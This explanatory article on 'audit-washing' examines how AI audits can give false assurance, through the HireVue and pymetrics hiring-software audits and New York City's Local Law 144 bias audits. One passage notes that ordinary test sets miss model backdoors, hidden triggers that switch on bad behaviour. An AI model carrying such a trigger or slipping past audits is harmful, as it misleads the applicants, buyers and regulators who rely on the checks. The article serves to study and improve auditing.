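# Audit-washing: AI audits and evaluations that give false assurance

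## What an AI audit is and what audit-washing means

An AI audit is an assessment of an AI system, or of the practices of the company that develops it, against stated expectations, to hold someone to account. Audit-washing is claiming credit for an audit that could not have exposed the faults that matter. Audits are useful mainly to people who cannot inspect a system themselves, such as a job applicant, a judge or a hospital buying software. They see the verdict and have to trust the work behind it.

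The word "audit" also describes two older practices. In a financial audit, a company must open its books to an accountant. In the audit studies that social scientists began in the 1960s, researchers tested from the outside whether employers and lenders obeyed the new civil rights laws. The computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, in an interview for Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), puts AI audits in the second tradition and gives an early example. American Airlines ran a flight-booking system called SABRE, and rival airlines noticed that their flights kept disappearing from its search results. They compiled the evidence without seeing the code. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias". Many of the audits that companies now advertise are more like financial audits, except that the company usually decides what the auditor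 can examine.

### What counts as an audit

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) defined an audit more strictly, as an independent assessment of a named target, against stated expectations, for the sake of accountability. They used this definition to select the 341 academic audit studies they reviewed. It excludes a study of a toy model that the researchers trained themselves, because there is no real target. It also excludes a paper on abstract fairness that has no bearing on how anyone will judge a particular system, because the paper isn't aimed at accountability. The expectations can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as tight as a numerical threshold. The standard, rule or threshold the auditor judges by is the audit's criterion.

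An audit requires independence, but Birhane and colleagues allow the auditor to work for the company that built the system, as long as the auditor is separate from the team that built it. Diakopoulos (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Auditing AI Behavior*. When a product team checks its own product, he would call that an "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit.

An evaluation usually means a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. An audit may include many evaluations or none. For example, an auditor examining a developer's safety governance might read release records and interview staff without ever testing the model. A benchmark score is not an audit if nobody has stated what score would be acceptable or what follows from a bad one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is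 true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. The paper's ideal audit of a leading AI company includes both evaluation and verification.

A certificate records that a system or company met the criterion. The developer can swap the model, loosen a filter or connect a new tool the day after the auditor leaves and still hold the certificate. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose certificates that lapse automatically once the auditor's assumptions no longer hold.

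An internal review is a company's check of its own work, often measured against goals it set itself and with no duty to publish the results. Some are good. Amazon, for example, abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, a case that became public in 2018. But outsiders seldom hear of such results, so they cannot tell a careful review that found nothing from a careless one.

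### Auditors and their access

Auditors are usually classified by their distance from the company they audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, defines first-party auditors as the company's own staff, second-party auditors as its contractors, and third-party auditors as outsiders with no contract, such as journalists and academics. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who co-wrote the survey, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* that insiders could do an excellent job but do not tell the public what they find, that contractors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, and that third parties publish their findings but have the least access.

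Writers use these labels differently. Brundage and colleagues count contracted outside organisations as third parties. In this broader sense, which is now common, a third-party auditor is one outside the developer and its customers, though the developer often pays the auditor or controls its access. Birhane and colleagues instead call any auditor with a contract "internal". The same consultancy can therefore be called an internal, second-party or third-party auditor, and a company advertising its audit can choose the most flattering label without lying.

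Access comes in four kinds, which Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define as follows:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs to the system and see its outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while running), and lets the auditor train it further.
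- Outside-the-box access covers the surroundings of the model: source code, training data, documentation, details of deployment and the results of the company's own tests.

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the necessary minimum. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of leading AI systems in December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only black-box access.

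### Where "audit-washing" comes from

The worry about audit-washing predates the term. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), commenting on an audit of hiring software, included the complaint that audits without standards make whatever the company has built look legitimate. Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School and Julia Tréhu of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, popularized the term. In *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Tréhu (2022) warned that without clearer specifications and more independent auditors, AI auditing risked becoming AI audit washing. The full version of their report is the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*.

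They compare audit-washing to greenwashing, in which a company gains a reputation for sustainability through cosmetic or trivial steps. A company that submits to a weak audit can likewise "claim credit without doing the work". They also argue that a bad audit can draw attention away from harms or even excuse them, because it creates a "permission structure" around a badly designed system.

One of their examples shows how that might work. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to get an outside assessment of its privacy programme. The assessment compares the company with its own goals, not an external standard. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it several times during the same period, and some of those rulings suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Anyone complaining about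 Google's privacy practices then had a clean report to argue against. The mechanism is plausible, and Goodman and Tréhu illustrate it with cases, but they do not measure how often a bad audit leaves people worse off than no audit would.

Their remedy is to make every audit answer four questions.

A description of an AI audit should identify the auditor and cover their qualifications, independence and access to data, since a self-audit, an audit by a hired auditor and a government audit deserve different amounts of trust.

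An audit's findings depend on what the auditor examines and when. An AI system includes its code, its training data, and the people who set its goals and can overrule it, so an auditor who looks only at the code will miss the rest. A system that does well in a laboratory may also do badly once it is in use.

The purpose of an audit may be to check compliance with a law or to assure customers that a product works as advertised. Either way, falling short needs to have some consequence.

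*How* does the auditor judge? If each auditor brings a private method and standard, nobody can compare the results.

Goodman and Tréhu apply these questions to the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018. Two outside auditors, Laura Murphy and Megan Cacace, published their final report in July 2020 and found the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". It was clear who the auditors were, but the scope and method followed no established standard. Nothing obliged Facebook to act, and its chief operating officer said it would not make every change the auditors wanted. Goodman and Tréhu treat this as a lesson in the risk of audit-washing. The case is better kept separate from audit-washing, because the auditors did expose serious faults and the failure came afterwards, when the company was free to choose among their recommendations.

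### Three routes to a superficial audit

An audit is substantive if it would probably have reported a serious fault in the system had there been one, and ceremonial if it would probably have passed the system either way. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit assessed nine government algorithms against a published framework and failed six of them, so its audit was clearly not ceremonial. Audits become ceremonial in three main ways, all of which can occur in a single audit.

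One form of audit-washing is using a checklist in place of testing. A developer can truthfully answer yes to many questions, such as whether it has a risk policy and whether an executive signed it, while its model misbehaves. Brundage and colleagues contrast this with penetration testing in computer security, where testers look for unexpected ways to break in and chain small weaknesses together. Financial auditing has long had the same problem, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) takes from that field the word "ceremonial" for an audit that has become rote. Sometimes the standard itself is at fault, because auditors can comply with its wording without delivering what its drafters wanted. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines this form of audit-washing.

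An audit can also give false assurance by relying on developer-supplied evidence, meaning data, test results or documents that the auditor takes from the company without producing or checking them. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly outside audits of very large online platforms. The German Marshall Fund report interprets the law as requiring auditors to verify only that the platform assessed its risks and that its countermeasures fit its own findings. An auditor who checks only this has no reason to look for risks the platform overlooked. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which differ largely in how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, the auditor runs some tests but accepts the company's written statements about how it trained the model. At the next, the auditor also repeats a sample of the company's own tests to check the reported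 results.

In shallow testing, the auditor tests the system too little or too weakly. A modern AI system has so many possible inputs that an auditor with black-box access has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues point out that ordinary test sets miss failures such as backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. Auditors also need skill at elicitation, the hard task of getting a model to show its full ability in a test through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The AI company Anthropic said that when its staff read the evaluation group METR's final report on one of its models, they realised they could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour had they known more about its approach. A thorough test can also be too narrow. The early outside audits of OpenAI's GPT-4 concentrated on dangerous capabilities and do not appear to have covered discrimination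 or misinformation.

A sincere developer and a sincere auditor can produce an audit as uninformative as a fraudulent one. *Addressing the regulatory gap* distinguishes intentional false assurance from audits that people simply perform badly. The two need different remedies, since punishing fraud doesn't help an honest auditor who lacks the tools. Motives can make the problem worse, because a developer can pass on only its favourable results, and an auditor paid by the audited company has a reason not to look too hard. Auditors are also less able to catch deception than error. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at their two lower levels to detect some honest mistakes but probably not deliberate deception, and the two higher levels were not yet feasible when they wrote. The public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, while the auditor has promised something much more modest. Accountants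 call this the expectations gap.

### What a pass is worth

The sensitivity of an audit is the probability that it reports a fault when one exists. It determines how much a pass should reassure anyone, as a calculation with illustrative figures shows.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI systems, 300 have a serious fault. Auditors pass 95% of the 700 sound systems, or 665. If their sensitivity is only 20%, they catch 60 of the faulty systems and pass the other 240. A buyer who chooses one of the 905 systems that passed then has about a 27% chance of getting a faulty one, compared with 30% before the audit. If the sensitivity were 90%, only 30 faulty systems would pass, and the buyer's chance of getting one would drop to about 4%.

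In general, if *f* is the share of systems with a fault, *s* the sensitivity and *p* the share of sound systems that pass, then

chance of a fault after a pass = *f*(1 − *s*) / [*f*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *f*)*p*]

An audit that catches only 5% of faulty systems passes the other 95%, the same rate at which it passes sound systems, so a pass leaves the chance of a fault at 30%. Such an audit is purely ceremonial, but its certificate would look the same as one from auditors who catch 90% of faulty systems.

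Even the auditors who catch only 20% of faulty systems fail 60 faulty systems and 35 sound ones, so about 63% of the systems they fail are faulty. A fail from a weak auditor therefore deserves attention, even though a pass is little evidence that a system is sound.

A good track record doesn't prove that an auditor is strong, either. If only 5% of systems were faulty to begin with, about 4% of the systems that weak auditors passed would turn out to be faulty. Their record would look as good as the strong auditors' did above, but only because their clients had better systems.

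Researchers seldom measure the sensitivity of real AI audits, meaning the share of faulty systems they catch, because they would need to know which systems are faulty. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) solved this problem for one of their tasks by training 1,650 small classifiers and comparing a simulated auditor's estimate of each one's bias with the true figure. They describe the procedure as suited to a researcher in a controlled setting, not to a working auditor. An auditor at a real company has no true figures to check against, so if a faulty system passes, the mistake is discovered only if something later goes wrong.

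## HireVue and pymetrics: audits commissioned by sellers of hiring software

In 2020, two American companies that sell software for screening job applicants paid outsiders to check it for bias. HireVue, whose customers included Unilever and Hilton, hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*. The startup pymetrics hired computer scientists at Northeastern University, led by Christo Wilson. Both products passed, but the two audits were very different.

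HireVue's software scored applicants on recorded video interviews, and in 2019 an executive said that facial analysis could account for 10% to 30% of a score, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. A privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the company's "opaque, proprietary algorithm", according to EPIC's *In re HireVue*. The AI fairness expert on HireVue's advisory board resigned because the company would not drop video analysis.

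### ORCAA's audit of HireVue

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the use of HireVue's ready-made assessments in early-career and campus hiring. Applicants answered questions on a webcam and played psychometric games, and algorithms turned the results into scores for eight competencies, such as adaptability and problem solving. The employer then interviewed the highest-ranked applicants, rejected the lowest-ranked and sent the rest to a human reviewer. ORCAA did not cover HireVue's custom assessments, which predict an outcome the client chooses, such as sales or length of service.

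ORCAA described its audit as "an extended conversation". Its staff read HireVue's documents and interviewed HireVue's teams, a client, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants. They asked these people how the algorithm could fail and what that would mean for them. They arranged the concerns on a grid and worked out with HireVue how it would address the most pressing ones. The auditors also tried the games as candidates would, according to HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022).

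The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reported that ORCAA did not examine HireVue's code or training data. HireVue denies withholding anything. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told HR Brew that ORCAA asked for several specific analyses of the data and models and received all of them. Even by her account, HireVue's own scientists supplied the analyses. ORCAA also took HireVue's word that it had made the fixes it reported.

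HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, usually because they contained too little speech. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority applicants more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in human review rates. ORCAA gave no figures on whether these applicants then scored better or worse.

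Interviews are a poor way to find faults in software. HireVue told ORCAA that it tested each model for compliance with the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that each group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If a programming error had invalidated those tests, the documents would not have shown it, and the people ORCAA interviewed would probably not have known. ORCAA read about the tests but did not rerun them. It still concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", and made the sweeping claim that HireVue "ensures that every assessment complies" with the main legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age.

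### How HireVue announced the result

In a press release on 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA's conclusion but changed "The assessments", which meant the ready-made ones, to "[HireVue] assessments". The change made the conclusion seem to cover everything the company sold. The press release also called the audited product "a representative use case", although ORCAA had warned that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall" and explained that it had encouraged the company to pick a hard one.

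Zuloaga (2021) again described the assessment as representative in *Industry leadership*, a blog post published the same day. SHRM's trade-press article *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* also called it representative, but added that the audit was not comprehensive.

The press release also announced that HireVue had removed visual analysis from its new assessments in early 2020. The company presented this as a separate decision, and ORCAA confirmed that the phase-out had begun before the audit. But some older models still used facial features until their annual review, and a hurried reader could easily have thought that the auditors had cleared them. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, objected to this in Fast Company. In *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, Engler (2021) wrote that the audit had not examined the assessments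 that drew the criticism, which used facial analysis or predicted job performance. ORCAA had recorded worries about facial features, such as the software flagging people with head coverings more often, but listed them beside HireVue's plan to phase the features out.

Readers had to accept legal terms before they could compare the press release with the report. Engler could not quote the report because downloading it required him to agree not to share it. ORCAA did not offer its own copy, and *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) sent readers to HireVue to download it. O'Neil declined to comment to Engler and told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit, so HireVue could summarise her work in public without her correcting it. By April 2022, HR Brew reported that the full reports were available on HireVue's website.

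HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied that the company had mischaracterised the audit. Zuloaga correctly pointed out that the press release named the specific use, and argued that this use overlapped substantially with the assessments most HireVue candidates take. That may well be true, but the company called the use "representative" in its account of the audit, and the auditor had declined to say that it was.

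### Northeastern's audit of pymetrics

An employer that uses pymetrics has its best staff play twelve short games. The software compares their play with that of other people and learns to pick out applicants who play in a similar way. A model typically learns from only 50 to 100 of these high performers. Before release, pymetrics tests it on more than 10,000 past players who volunteered their gender and ethnicity, and it promises not to release a model that fails the four-fifths rule. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how they checked that promise. They had five questions:

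- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to the two gender and five ethnic groups that US regulators define?
- Do the models use demographic data as an input?
- Can corrupted or deliberately biased training data get an unfair model past the test?
- Do safeguards exist against careless or malicious staff?
- Does the way pymetrics prepares its data make the test misleading?

The auditors received source code, internal manuals and eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. Seven came from finished client projects, and one of those came with its full data. pymetrics knew that an audit was under way but not which tests the auditors would run. At the end, the auditors watched an employee train and release a model to confirm that the code they had studied was the code in use.

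The auditors found that the fairness test was correct and that the models took no demographic inputs. They then tried to defeat the test as a dishonest client might, with full control of the training data. Such a client could, for example, have one employee play the games 50 times and invent 50 performance records. Every attack failed because the software either corrected the bias or blocked non-compliant models. But nothing in the software stopped a dishonest pymetrics data scientist from skipping the fairness test and uploading a biased model. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors considered reasonable.

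The question about data preparation took the most statistical work. When a player skips part of a game, pymetrics fills the gap with the median value for all players. The auditors found that both the missing data and the style of play often differed between demographic groups, so the median might suit some groups worse than others and make the product unfair to them. They had the data to check this, so they filled the gaps by several other methods and reran the fairness test on the model from the complete project. The model still passed at the cut-offs pymetrics normally uses.

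The auditors could not directly check whether the players in the fairness test resembled real applicants, so they relied on an internal pymetrics study and on summary data from the company. They also assumed that the code and data were genuine. Engler's later comparison of the two audits for Brookings, *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, recommends that auditors generally not assume good faith.

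Northeastern University's contract with pymetrics set a price of $104,465, payable in three instalments. The summary of Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, describes the payments as "up-front", but the body of the report, like the contract, describes instalments. The auditors say they received all the money before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not withhold the fee over a bad result.

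Pymetrics could see any publication 30 days ahead, fix problems and have the fixes mentioned, but it could not edit or block the results. It could distribute the final report only in full and unedited. Wilson put the contract, the budget and the report online, with one section removed at the company's request because it described proprietary methods.

Four pymetrics employees, including the chief executive, Frida Polli, co-authored the academic paper. According to a note in the paper, they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results, and Wilson writes in *Algorithm Audits* that the auditors alone wrote the final report. Many researchers in the field still objected, and *Who Audits the Auditors?* mentions their open letter against pymetrics' marketing of a "third-party audit" that the company had paid for and co-written. The survey classes both this audit and ORCAA's as second-party.

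### What the pymetrics pass left out

Northeastern and pymetrics agreed in advance that the auditors would not question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of groups, such as Black women. Checking sex and race separately can miss a large gap. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and 60 White women, 60 Black men, 50 White men and 40 Black women pass. The pass rate is 55% for men and 50% for women, and 55% for White applicants and 50% for Black applicants, so the tool easily satisfies the rule for both sex and race. Yet Black women pass at only two-thirds the rate of Black men.

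The auditors also left out customised models and the yearly checks that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use. The largest omission was that they did not assess whether the games predict job performance. Wilson told HR Brew that he did not feel entirely qualified to judge this because he is not a cognitive scientist. pymetrics had shown his team a confidential presentation of its own validation studies, and the team urged the company to publish them. In 2022 Polli said a validation study was under review.

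This matters because the four-fifths rule compares only the rates at which groups pass. A lottery with enough applicants would satisfy it, because every group would win at about the same rate. An applicant whom pymetrics rejected could therefore learn from the audit that the company had tested for group differences, but not whether there was a good reason for the rejection.

HireVue separately commissioned and published an audit of the evidence behind its assessments by Landers Workforce Science, a consultancy in workplace psychology (HireVue, 2020). ORCAA had considered only whether the algorithms' scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would give, not whether the scores predicted performance at work.

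### The case for a narrow audit

Some critics thought such audits could do harm. Sloane's *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* warned that they can become "toothless reputation polishers" and can legitimise technology based on pseudoscience. If an applicant's face or style of play reveals little about how they would do the job, evidence that the software treats groups equally makes it look respectable but no more useful. Ryan Carrier, who runs the auditor-training organisation ForHumanity, told HR Brew that reports like these were "a consulting gig", because no independent standard governed them. Liz O'Sullivan, a co-founder of the AI monitoring company Arthur, called ORCAA's analysis very thoughtful but said that HireVue had undermined the whole field by turning the analysis into marketing.

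ORCAA had argued in its report that HireVue deserved credit for volunteering, since no law required an audit and most companies did not commission one. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, later told VentureBeat that complaints about how HireVue released the results were better understood as a symptom of missing legal standards. O'Neil gave The Markup a reason to go easy on companies that volunteer. She said she most often lost work because a company's lawyers feared that an audit would find a problem the company could not fix, and that it could then no longer claim ignorance. Wilson's team hoped that a published example would encourage other companies to open their code.

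This is a good argument for doing the audits. HireVue learned about the short answers, and even Brookings grants that the audit gave the public slightly more than a private review would have. But the argument does little to justify the press release, since HireVue could have had the same benefits while describing ORCAA's work accurately. ORCAA weakened its own case by calling a voluntary audit evidence that HireVue "cares about issues of fairness and bias", since a company facing a federal complaint has other reasons to want an audit.

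The charge of audit-washing therefore fits HireVue's publicity better than ORCAA's interviews, although ORCAA's broad wording made the publicity easier. Northeastern's audit of pymetrics was narrow but substantive, because it would probably have revealed a broken fairness test. When Polli mentioned the audit in Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, she kept fairly close to its subject, bias by race or gender. The company's marketing was looser. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) compared an AI audit to the safety tests of a new car, but Northeastern had mostly inspected the company's own testing procedure and had a full set of data for only one hiring model.

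Engler suggests that money explains part of the difference in rigour, since the academics had other income and ORCAA depended on clients. That is plausible, but two audits are too few to confirm or rule it out. The teams also had different skills and aims.

### The products since

HireVue still sells automated assessments, and now also an "AI Interviewer". Its *Speed without science is a liability* lists "full audit trails", or records that someone could examine later, among the things hiring software should provide. According to HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025), its platform does not make recruitment decisions, so an applicant who wants to challenge one must go to the employer. In the use that ORCAA audited, employers used HireVue's scores to reject the lowest-ranked applicants.

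Polli became chief data scientist at Harver, a hiring software company whose website carries the pymetrics white paper. Researchers still use the Northeastern audit as a model, for example in *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025). Companies have moved towards legally required audits. Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar* reported that Harver and HireVue both arranged audits to help customers comply with New York City's law on hiring software. ORCAA now sells such audits.

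Sellers have continued to overstate audit results since the change. In July 2025 the audit firm BABL AI assessed Harver's Soft Skills Platform under the New York law. A note published with BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) says the findings indicate compliance with the audit requirements, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased".

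## New York City's Local Law 144: bias audits required by law

HireVue and pymetrics volunteered for their audits and agreed on the scope with the auditors in advance. New York City tried to remove that freedom with Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021. The law forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. The city prescribed the calculation, which should stop auditors from choosing a flattering method, and required employers to publish the results, which should stop employers from hiding bad ones. In practice, employers still make many of the decisions, including whether the law applies to them.

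### What employers must do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or a promotion, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the rules of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. DCWP began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

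An employer that uses such a tool must have had it audited within the past year, and must post a summary of the results on its website with the date it started using the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, at least ten business days beforehand. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

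Auditors don't count as independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if they have a job with or a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. This definition still lets the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor. In the rules' example, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor data it has collected from several employers. The city thus treats evidence supplied by the vendor as the normal basis for an audit.

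### The impact ratio

For a tool that picks candidates to go forward, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. The impact ratio compares that rate with the best one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

In the city's worked example, the tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. The pymetrics audit left out combined groups such as Black women, so the law requires more in this respect.

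A ratio of 0.84 satisfies the four-fifths rule, the federal rule of thumb that HireVue and pymetrics also used, but Local Law 144 sets no passing score. DCWP confirmed in its 2023 answers to common questions that the law does not "require any specific actions based on the results", according to Mondaq's *New York City Releases New Guidance On Law Regulating Use Of Automated* (2023). Under this law, an employer can keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.3 if it publishes the figure, but it breaks the law if it fails to post the summary, even when the ratio is a perfect 1. On its web page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites the public to report a missing audit, summary or notice, but doesn't list a bad result as something to report.

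Other laws do forbid discrimination, and a published ratio could help someone who sues under them. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to expressly recognise disparate impact, which means that a practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a group, even if nobody intended that effect. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* contrasts this with an April 2025 presidential order that told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Local Law 144 therefore requires employers to publish possible evidence against themselves, which helps explain why so few have done so.

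Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them, and for these the city uses a different rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Employers seldom use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 200 men and 200 women take a test, and half of each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 40 people, and 30 of them are men, men get interviews at three times the rate of women while the audit shows perfect equality. In *Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 study of 116 published audits, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues call the median an unrealistic choice for this reason and want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores.

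Auditors may also omit ratios for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's worked example, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.79 for Native American or Alaska Native women. They are 17 of roughly 2,600 applicants, so an auditor could leave them out. The exemption has a decent statistical reason, since the tool selected seven of the 17 women and one more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But it leaves the smallest groups with little protection under the law, and Gerchick and colleagues often found no ratio for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native applicants.

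### How pooled data can hide a disparity

A single employer may have too few applicants for reliable statistics, so the rules let auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Combining data from different kinds of jobs can hide a disparity, as an invented example with two jobs shows.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75, for women |
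| Job B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70, for women |
| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 400 (30%) | 149 of 400 (37%) | 0.81, for men |

In each job, the tool selects women at a lower rate than men, and both ratios fall below four-fifths. In the pooled figures, women have the higher selection rate, and the lowest ratio is just above four-fifths. This happens because most of the women applied for job A, where the tool selects nearly half of all applicants, while most of the men applied for job B, where it selects fewer than one in five. The pooled comparison between the sexes therefore also reflects the difference between the jobs. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

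An auditor who followed the rules could publish only the last row. A woman applying for either job would then read that the tool slightly favours women.

Nobody outside the audit firms can tell how often this happens in real audits. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits they studied, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. An employer that has never used a tool may rely on an audit that contains none of its own data. That is sensible, since it has no such data yet, but other companies' figures are a weak guide to what the tool will do, because employers set different cut-off scores and attract different applicants.

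### Null compliance

Soon after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and transparency notices from 13, about 3%.

The absence of an audit doesn't show that the other employers were breaking the law, because an outsider doesn't know whether they needed one. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." Some employers may not use hiring software at all. Others may use it but have decided that it falls outside the law, which depends on how much weight they give its output. Two companies can run identical software and have different legal duties because a recruiter at one of them makes the final decision, and outsiders have only the company's own description of how much the recruiter's judgment counts. An employer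 may also have sent its notice by email, or posted its audit where the students didn't look.

The term describes only what the public can know about an employer's compliance. Of the 373 employers without an audit, some were probably violating the law and others were certainly not required to comply, but the study could not distinguish between them.

Null compliance also affects how to interpret the published audits. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the students found 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. This could equally mean that hiring software is mostly fair or that employers with bad results kept them private. Wright and colleagues calculate that a full year of violations would cost an employer at most $547,500, while a discrimination case could cost far more, so a cautious lawyer could advise against publishing a poor ratio. The employer could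 also avoid the law altogether by changing how much weight its recruiters give the score. Because employers can decide whether they are covered, publication is partly voluntary, and the high ratios in the published audits are weak evidence about employers that published nothing.

### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, including researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. Because the city keeps no central register, they searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and compiled the figures into one dataset. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one position. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% of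 those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

Just over half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier sample, in which 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because one audit can report dozens of ratios. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone. The required calculation can therefore reveal disparities, so these audits are not ceremonial in the simple sense of always looking clean.

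#### Applicants of unknown race or sex

The published ratios leave out everyone whose race or sex the auditor doesn't know. This excluded some applicants in 83% of the audits, and more than half of the applicants in several. Auditors must report how many people they left out, but DCWP does not let them replace the missing information with "imputed or inferred data", such as a guess at someone's race from their surname.

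Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could shift the results. If *x* applicants are missing, the extreme cases are that all of them belong to one group and that the tool rejected or selected every one:

selected / (applied + *x*) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

The city's worked example has 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 of 640, or 27%, and their impact ratio would drop from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool had instead selected all 250, the ratio would be 1.27. Women are a much larger group, and their impact ratio would still be 0.81 in the worst case.

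When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits that gave the necessary numbers, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if the missing applicants all came from a single group, which they concede is unlikely. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants are spread across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure falls to 28%. The results show that a published ratio of 0.9 can be compatible with a serious disparity, which a reader of the summary would have to do the arithmetic to notice. They do not show that the tools discriminate.

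The paper recommends that auditors also publish the selection rate for people who didn't state their race. This would narrow the uncertainty with little extra work, because auditors usually know what the tool did with these people. If the tool in the worked example had selected 110 of the 250, then at worst all 140 it rejected were Black, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.62.

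#### Invented applicants and repeated results

If there isn't enough historical data from a tool's use for a statistically significant audit, the rules let the auditor use "test data", which they define only as data that isn't historical data. About 16% of the reports used test data, and 75% used historical data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used.

They found that some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a standard random-number function. Such scores differ between groups only by chance, whatever the hiring software does. An audit based on them could not have detected bias in the tool, so it was merely ceremonial. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

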